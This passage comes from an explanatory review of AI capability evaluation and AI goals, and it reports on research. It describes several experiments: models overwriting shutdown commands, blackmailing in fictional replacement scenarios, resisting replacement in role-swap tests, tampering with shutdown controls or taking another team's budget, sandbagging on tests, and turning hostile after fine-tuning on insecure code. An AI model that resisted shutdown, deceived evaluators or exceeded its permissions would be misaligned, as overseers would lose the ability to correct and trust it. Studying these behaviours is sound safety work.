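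Park and colleagues also found that models with similar scores can have different patterns of failure. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached comparable accuracy when they could reason, but reasoning helped Sonnet 4 more on the problems that the students found easy, and Sonnet 4.5 more on those they found hard.

Two other studies found that AI models fail at tasks most people would call simple. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, took well-known puzzles and changed them to make the answers trivial. Even reasoning models failed some of them. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models averaged 100% at addition but struggled to count zeros, a task that economists give to people because it requires patience and hardly any skill. Newer models may have overcome these weaknesses.

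There is also evidence that people and models fail alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday problems about cause and effect to 142 people and 46 models. The people were right 71% of the time, and small changes in wording caused errors in both groups, often on the same problems. But the strongest models, which scored up to 90%, resembled people less. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) likewise found that as models improve, the difficulty of a problem for them matches its difficulty for people less closely. If this continues, how hard people find a problem will be least useful for predicting whether the most capable systems can solve it.

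### Forecasts that the Riemann proof overtook

Experts know far more about AI than most people in these experiments, but many were surprised in 2026. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of these problems by the end of the year. Prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds of being solved.

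One surprise doesn't prove that a 10% forecast was unreasonable, since about one in ten events given that chance should happen. Tao's date was also only a guess. Still, all these forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

The year's best-known results came in roughly the order a mathematician would have expected, ending with the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for 167 years. The difficulty of the problems for people was a reasonable guide to this order, but not to how quickly one result would follow another. Experts have also expected too much of AI, as Hinton did when he predicted that it would replace radiologists.

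### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Some researchers measure how long a task takes a person instead of guessing how difficult it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%.

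For example, an agent that succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of two hours. This doesn't mean it can work alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argues that growth has since reached about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a forecast, based partly on the earlier trend, that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By February of that year, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In May, when METR added an early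 version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR had too few tasks that were long enough to challenge the best models. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. With so few difficult tasks left, small decisions by the analysts affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier ones.

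A deeper problem is that tasks that take people longer may not be harder for AI. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, another forum discussion, points out that some Claude models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. This could be partly chance, because there were so few long tasks. But METR itself reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time alone can't explain such different results on tasks of similar length.

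METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The people it hires to do the tasks know no more about the project than a new employee would, so an expert who already knew the work might finish much faster.

The time a task takes people is still useful for tracking progress, since models generally succeed less often at longer tasks and the trend has been fairly regular. It is much less useful for deciding what to trust a model with. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use at work if nobody can tell where it is reliable.

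The time horizon is also a weak basis for reassurance. Suppose criminals need an agent to do something that takes an expert two hours, and the agent's horizon is two hours. The agent could have that horizon because it has a 50% chance at every two-hour task, or because it can always do half of these tasks and never the other half. In the first case, if its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts about 97% of the time. In the second, repeated attempts won't help, and the outcome depends on which half this task belongs to.

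### Easy failures and dangerous abilities

Inability arguments, such as the case for limiting AI to science, depend on judgements like these. A tempting but invalid version has three steps:

1. The system fails at something easy, such as counting zeros.
2. Breaking into a company's network is much harder than counting zeros.
3. Therefore, the system can't break into a company's network.

"Easy" and "harder" here mean easy and harder for people. The conclusion would follow only if any system that could do the harder task could also do the easier one, and uneven systems often can't. Failing the easy task does matter when the dangerous task includes it. If the only way into the network required counting zeros in an image, a system that couldn't count them couldn't get in, at least until someone gave it a program that counts them.

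Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a similar mistake in judging programs that label images. Researchers can make such a program label a picture as something completely different by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics took this as proof that the program had learned nothing meaningful about the objects it recognised. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the programs' errors with optical illusions, which fool people but don't lead anyone to conclude that people lack general intelligence. They argue that even the most capable AI systems will probably fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and that a few such failures show only that a system has blind spots.

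They also argue against inferring other abilities from an AI's striking successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they have the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people. Similarly, the Riemann proof is not evidence that Claude could deceive its developers for months or run a criminal organisation. Anyone who thinks it could or couldn't do these things needs more direct evidence.

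Overestimating a model can lead people to take extra precautions, but it can also lead them to rely on the model too much. A laboratory impressed by a model's mathematical ability might let it check other AI systems for dangerous behaviour without first testing whether it can do that well.

### Failures caused by the test

Even if a system fails at the dangerous task itself, that doesn't prove it can't do it. Linguists and psychologists distinguish what someone is able to do (competence) from what they do on a particular occasion (performance). A fluent French speaker may fail a French exam because the recording was too quiet.

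In an extreme case from Park and colleagues' results, GPT-5.1 got 8.8% of the exam problems right when it had to answer without reasoning first, and 93.2% when it could reason at length. A tester who had tried only the first setting would have concluded that the model was very bad at school mathematics. Small changes in wording can matter too. Zhou and colleagues note that a model may fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed when given "3913 + 92 =".

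Evaluators try to prevent such failures through elicitation, which means getting the best performance they can from a model. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses suitable software to connect the model to its tools and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough computing time. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, so METR looks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task.

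A test may also underestimate a model if the model can recognise the test and do badly on purpose. One countermeasure is to train the model on similar tasks and see whether its results suddenly improve. But the training may also teach it something new, so a sudden improvement is hard to interpret.

A sound inability argument would need at least the following:

- The evaluators describe the harm and every realistic way the system could cause it, and identify at least one step in each that the system can't do. They don't need to show that it fails at every step, because one missing step is enough to block a route.
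- They test this step directly, or something very close to it, without relying on a task that people merely consider easier.
- They give the system the tools and human help it could have in real use. An AI that can't solve a visual puzzle might pay someone to do it.
- They elicit the system's abilities at least as well as a determined user could, with enough time to reason and many attempts.

Testing whether a system lacks an ability requires many attempts. If a system fails a step 50 times in a row, and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Six failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate as high as 39%. METR's six runs per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but not to rule out a particular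 dangerous ability.

A successful argument would also apply only to one model with one set of tools, so evaluators would have to repeat their tests whenever either changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and measuring a time horizon typically takes METR at least one to two weeks.

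## Goals attributed to AI by analogy with humans and animals

An AI able to cause a disaster still needs some reason to do so. People tend to predict what AI systems will pursue by starting from humans and animals, whose motives we know. In the debate over AI takeover, both sides accuse each other of anthropomorphism. Sceptics think that people who fear a takeover are projecting a primate's ambitions onto a machine. Those who fear a takeover reply that it is equally anthropomorphic to assume that only something with a primate's appetites would seek power, or that a machine will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

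### Whether seeking power requires an evolved drive

In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the sceptics' case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals have drives to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them.
2. Intelligence is the ability to use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and does not supply the goal.
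3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.
4. They will therefore not try to dominate people of their own accord.

LeCun and Zador point out that female Asian elephants are very intelligent and cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. They suggest that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published by Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he calls the idea that AI will subjugate us dubious. Elsewhere in the book, he says that people who hold this idea confuse being intelligent with wanting something.

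Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the third step. He thinks competition between companies and between armies already amounts to natural selection among AI systems and will make them selfish, according to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that evolution can be alarming because the pests and bacteria that best evade our efforts to destroy them are the ones that reproduce.

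But selection doesn't always favour selfishness. Over thousands of years, farmers have made cattle more docile by choosing which animals reproduce. As long as developers and customers decide which models have successors, the selection pressure on AI is closer to breeding. It would be more like the pressure antibiotics put on bacteria if AI systems could copy themselves and people were trying to delete them.

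### Power as a means to other ends

An agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, so LeCun and Zador's conclusion doesn't follow even if AI has no evolved drives. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't win games while off. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence*. The idea, now called instrumental convergence, is that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect rare stamps both have a use for money, even if neither cares about money itself.

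In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for a class of simplified decision problems. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among four others. If we pick its goal at random, so that each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, continued operation is best for four goals in five. If a running agent can choose among 99 outcomes, continued operation is best for 99% of goals. But developers don't pick goals at random, so the result doesn't show which goals training produces.

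The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the argument with LeCun in a 2019 online debate, using the example of a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is "dead". LeCun replied that the robot would no longer have that reason to keep running once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that engineers would have to be extremely foolish to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

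Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering the cup and 0 to everything else, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises the expected value from 0.9 to 1, so the robot has a reason to disable it. If its designers add a safeguard that subtracts 0.2 for disabling the switch, doing so has an expected value of only 0.8, and the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. But the robot could also prevent a shutdown by locking the kitchen door or persuading its owner to leave the house, so the penalty has to cover those actions too.

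LeCun's reply is reasonable, but he abandons the argument from evolution in making it, because safety then depends on engineers choosing limited goals and effective safeguards rather than on machines lacking instincts. Instrumental convergence also has limits. It gives an agent a reason to seek power, but other things the agent values may outweigh that reason, and it is weak if the task is short or the agent can do little to prevent its own shutdown.

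### Whether intelligence brings morality

LeCun and Zador's second premise is close to a claim that many of their opponents accept, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. Bostrom used this separation of intelligence from goals to argue that a brilliant AI need not be good, whereas the sceptics use it to argue that such an AI need not want power.

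The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes the paper in which Bostrom introduced the term "orthogonality thesis". He wrote that members of an intelligent social species might be loyal to their group, resent those who don't contribute and worry about their reputation, but that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". This is a good answer to someone who expects AI to become kind because wise people are often kind. People who grow wiser usually begin with some concern for others, which reflection can extend. Reflection could not do this for an AI that began with no such concern.

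*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* objects that there may be objective moral facts, which its author thinks is about 85% likely. A sufficiently intelligent being might discover these facts, as it might discover facts about prime numbers, and act on them. The objection also requires that anyone who understands a moral fact will be moved by it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true even of people. Someone may sincerely believe that they ought to give more to charity but feel no inclination to do it, and a machine might likewise know every moral truth without being moved to act.

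The orthogonality thesis, though, is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues against defending the claim that an intelligent AI could have bad goals and then reasoning as if this showed that it probably will. An engineer could build a bridge that collapses on its first day, but we can't infer from this that the next bridge will probably collapse.

### Two objections to the argument for risk

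Eric Drexler, who proposed building AI as a set of separate services, argues that people who worry about takeover are themselves anthropomorphising AI. Omohundro and Bostrom reason about a rational agent, which has stable goals and chooses the actions that best achieve them. Drexler points out that theorists invented this model as an idealised description of human beings. An animal has one body, sees the world from one position, does one thing after another, and must survive and reproduce for its line to continue. An AI need not have any of these features. For example, a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and stopping one may make no difference to the task, so it isn't obvious what an AI with a drive for self-preservation would try to protect.

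The model can apply to other things even though it was based on humans. Probability theory began with gamblers' questions and now describes radioactive decay. Instrumental convergence requires only a system that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those that serve a goal. That system can be a single machine or a group of services. But Drexler is right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee such a system, so anyone who predicts power-seeking has to explain why developers would build one.

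The commercial reasons against separate services apply here too. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of a study discussed below, notes that the leading companies are working hard to build systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods. This doesn't show that the safer designs Drexler prefers are impossible.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021). They reconstruct the argument for risk from two premises, which they think use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. This premise needs general intelligence, which lets people step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. This premise needs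 only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a goal, whatever it is. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning, as in "nothing light is dark, feathers are light, so no feathers are dark."

A defender can reply by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. A system could outmanoeuvre people if it were much better than they are at predicting events, making plans and persuading others. These skills don't obviously require it to question its final goal, as a general can win a war without asking whether the war is just. The first premise then needs its own support, because it is uncertain how far such skills can extend without the ability to reflect.

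A second reply is that a superintelligent AI would reflect on its goals but wouldn't have to change them. It would judge them by some standard, which might be those same goals. Someone devoted to her children can consider whether to stop caring about them and decide not to, because stopping would be bad for the children. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't regard this as a danger from superintelligence.

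### Whether more intelligent systems are more coherent

The argument for risk also tends to assume that an AI will pursue its goal consistently. People, including highly intelligent ones, often don't. They might save for a house, then spend the money on a holiday and regret it. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, therefore proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

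He tested it by asking scientists he knew for their opinions. Four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people, and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. None of the participants knew his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

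Sohl-Dickstein calls the results of this opinion survey suggestive rather than definitive. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. He also notes that people may find intelligent creatures incoherent because they don't understand what the creatures are doing.

An agent can be less coherent without being less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 100 that applies only 30% of it would then have an effective ability of 30, compared with 8 for an agent with an ability of 10 that applies 80%. A reader who replied to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that its argument works only if a powerful agent must be more coherent than its victims to harm them. Humans, for example, drove the dodo to extinction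 without a consistent plan to do so.

In 2026 a team that included Sohl-Dickstein tried to measure coherence in AI systems directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, while one that gives a different reading each time has variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake.

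Their measure for programming tasks counts a passed test as 1 and a failed one as 0. The table applies it to an agent that attempts a program 30 times, looking at a single test of the code:

| Attempts that pass, out of 30 | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

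Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to disconnection. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between its two possible answers on almost every attempt.

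The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied more. This may be partly because a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one.

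Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or slightly more so. The team also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

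If an AI averages ten independent answers to a question, the variance falls to about a tenth. But an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a database. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They still worry about models that consistently pursue a bad goal because training rewarded it.

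*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this measure doesn't match what most people mean by incoherence. A model with tiny errors that are nearly all random would count as almost completely incoherent, even if it was extremely good at achieving its goals. The table shows the same problem, because incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves from 3 passes to 27 becomes much more "incoherent". The critique also says the researchers overstated their results on model size, since coherence stayed the same or rose with size in most experiments.

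In the discussion of the critique, members of the team agreed that their public summary had overstated some implications, and revised it. But one of them maintained that random errors are preferable to consistent ones, because a model with random errors would be less likely to stray from its intended goal in the same direction each time. He also argued that companies train models to make fewer errors, but do not control whether the remaining ones are random.

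The team also acknowledged that it had not studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt. An agent that single-mindedly pursued a different wrong goal on each attempt would score as highly incoherent, yet any one attempt could be dangerous. The study is good evidence that long tasks make failures less predictable, but weak evidence that a future AI couldn't carry out a harmful plan.

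### Reports of self-preservation and the lesson of the apes

Instrumental convergence predicts that capable agents will often try to avoid shutdown, and several experiments appear to show models doing so. In one from 2025, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. Some models overwrote the shutdown command. In another, Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional companies that planned to replace them, and some of the models resorted to blackmail.

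In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn that studies of AI "scheming" may repeat a famous mistake from attempts to teach apes language. An AI is scheming when it secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words creatively, though she might have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace later raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and recorded his conversations with his trainers. Terrace found from the recordings that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's longest "sentences", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests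 for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in research on scheming: it often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes behaviour in language that assumes human intentions. For example, in one widely known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. Fewer people have heard that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

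They also propose changing the story around an experiment. A model told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown may waver between the two instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver in the same way, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. If the two models waver equally often, the frightening story adds nothing to the evidence.

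The comparison is a warning about researchers and gives no evidence about whether AI systems have goals. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in theory and could be very serious. They also concede that the analogy fails in one respect, because AI, unlike chimpanzees, is improving quickly and has already mastered language.

### An experiment with exchanged roles

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided some of these weaknesses by measuring inconsistency instead of looking for alarming statements. They asked each model to compare an AI system already in use with a proposed replacement that scored slightly better on average on standard tests. Each model answered once in the role of the current system and once as the replacement, with the same scores both times.

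The researchers counted a case as self-preservation only if the model rejected the replacement when it played the current system but recommended it when it played the replacement. A model that gave the same recommendation in both roles was consistent, even if it advised against switching because the improvement was too small. They generated 1,000 scenarios, with average improvements of up to 5 percentage points, and tested 23 models.

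Thirteen of the models showed this pattern in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models playing the current system often invented drawbacks to switching, then dismissed them when playing the replacement. The pattern was strongest when the replacement was only a small improvement. In a variation where the current system was known to produce more dangerous code, six models still showed the pattern in about 31% to 78% of scenarios.

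As a control, the researchers asked models to judge the two systems as an outsider. In this role, the models often kept the old system when the improvement was tiny but switched when it was larger. In the models with the highest rates, the answers given as the current system differed most from those given as an outsider, so the inconsistency came mainly from resisting replacement.

The researchers also added sentences to the instructions of two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that answers immediately and one that reasons first:

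| Added instruction | Rate, immediate answer | Rate, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The answers will be compared with a competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Reasoning reduced the inconsistency considerably, but some models detected that they were being tested and may have inferred what the testers wanted. Even a direct instruction to accept replacement didn't eliminate the inconsistency. Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a robust objective that competes with instructions.

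That interpretation goes beyond the results. A model that has learned to speak for whichever system it represents could produce the same pattern without wanting to survive, just as a salesperson who moves to a rival firm may praise the product she criticised last week. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't reveal motives. A low rate isn't always reassuring either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared itself with real competitors, it agreed to be replaced by nearly all of them, including some with lower scores, so it may have been too deferential.

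### Four explanations of the same behaviour

At least four explanations could account for a model that resists shutdown or replacement, and each makes different predictions:

| Explanation | When the behaviour should occur |
|---|---|
| The model has learned a drive to preserve itself | Across many situations, even when survival doesn't help with the task |
| Survival is a means to finishing the task | When shutdown would prevent success, and not otherwise |
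| The model is imitating stories about threatened AIs | When the situation resembles such a story |
| The prompt is unclear or pushes the model towards resistance | Until someone rewrites the prompt |

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to finish some analyses before the computer it was using was taken out of service. It could ask for more time or tamper with the shutdown controls. Some shortcuts were less dramatic, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval.

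Each task came in eight versions, which varied one feature at a time, such as how much was at stake or whether the rules allowed the shortcut. The models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that the models could complete the task only by taking the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. We would expect this pattern if models break rules mostly to complete the task. But two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases, so the pattern may not hold for models in general.

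There is also good evidence that prompts matter. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that a later analysis attributed much of the shutdown resistance in the maths experiment to ambiguous instructions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the scenarios in the fictional-company experiment left harmful action as the only way for a model to protect its goal, and that models sometimes argued from the company's interests instead of their own. The review concludes that the evidence for self-preservation is positive but weak, and can't yet show whether models act this way as a means to an end or in reaction to the scenario.

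A learned drive to keep operating is possible, because developers can create something that looks like one. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on answers that treat its continued operation as valuable, for instance because shutdown would lose unfinished work. The model then argued against shutdown and replacement in new conversations, though in the example described it neither refused nor deceived anyone. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces this behaviour.

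*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. In the paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between "KEEP" and "STOP", and the paper warns that choosing "KEEP" doesn't demonstrate a motive.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to test, because training data contains a great many stories in which a computer resists being shut down, and almost any shutdown experiment resembles one. It is plausible for the blackmail experiment, which had a plot like a thriller's, but less so for an agent that borrows another team's budget. Researchers could test it by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without such stories. The explanation also depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from the character it is playing.

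The explanations can be true together, and an agent that disables its off switch causes the same immediate problem whichever one is correct, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions should fix an ambiguous prompt but may do little about a learned drive. If an agent resists shutdown in order to finish its task, developers need to make sure it prioritizes stopping when asked over finishing, and they should expect the problem to grow as agents take on longer tasks and find more ways to avoid interruption.

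## Human-like characters in language models

When a chatbot argues against being replaced, its argument may belong to a character that the underlying network has learned to simulate. Marks and colleagues think this idea explains much of what AI assistants do, and they call it the persona selection model. "Model" here means a theory, not a neural network. The theory has five steps:

1. During pretraining, the network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from science fiction.
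2. When a document contains a conversation with an AI assistant, the network has to predict what that assistant is like. It might be helpful, rude or manipulative, and the network in effect gives each possibility some weight.
3. Post-training supplies evidence about this character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. Each training example adds weight to the kinds of assistant that would give that reply and takes weight from the others.
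4. Some uncertainty remains, so the words of a conversation can still change which version of the Assistant appears.
5. The best way to predict what the AI will do is therefore to ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that this idea is original. The researcher Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus published similar ideas in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues did so in 2023.

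The theory depends on distinguishing the network from the character. Hamlet wants to avenge his father, but Shakespeare could write the play without wanting this himself. In the same way, the Assistant could have goals that the network lacks.

Some strange behaviour is easier to understand if language models play human-like characters learned from their training text. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why any developer would have trained it to write this, but most of the characters in its training text have bodies and clothes. In another case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, as it is for the AI in a well-known story about AI takeover. Because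 the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, the answer is evidence that the model knows such stories, not that it had been hiding a goal.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained a security flaw. The models then gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They praised dictators, for example, and recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight questions the researchers had selected were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

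When the researchers trained other models on the same flawed code but had the users ask for it as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would write each reply. Suppose the network gives some weight to three kinds of assistant, and then sees examples of a reply with a flaw that nobody asked for:

| Kind of assistant | Weight at the start | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
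|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% | 92% |
| Careless | 9% | 5% | 43% | 8% |
| Honest and competent | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

A malicious assistant would also give hostile answers to other questions, so the change spreads beyond programming. But if the user asks for flawed code for a course, all three kinds of assistant would probably supply it. The example then does not favor any of them, so the weights do not change.

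If this arithmetic were literally true, almost all the weight would be on the malicious assistant after 6,000 examples, yet the trained models still gave acceptable answers most of the time. Marks and colleagues accept that treating training purely as a way of updating on evidence is too simple.

The theory also covers less sinister cases. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, including answering that the United States had 38 states. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements saying that an AI assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it applied this fact about the character and wrote in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

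Other researchers have questioned how much of emergent misalignment has to do with character. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. Unusual training of any kind may therefore weaken a model's earlier good behaviour a little. When the researchers scored one set of answers in several ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the AI judge and how it treated borderline scores.

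A rate of 6% is therefore weak evidence of a hostile character. The comparison with insecure code requested for a course is better evidence, because the code is equally unusual in both cases. But the result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the version requested for a course.

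*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. This can't fully explain the misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had little safety training to lose. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

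### Looking for characters inside the network

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked inside the network, but first they showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and it became misaligned each time. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

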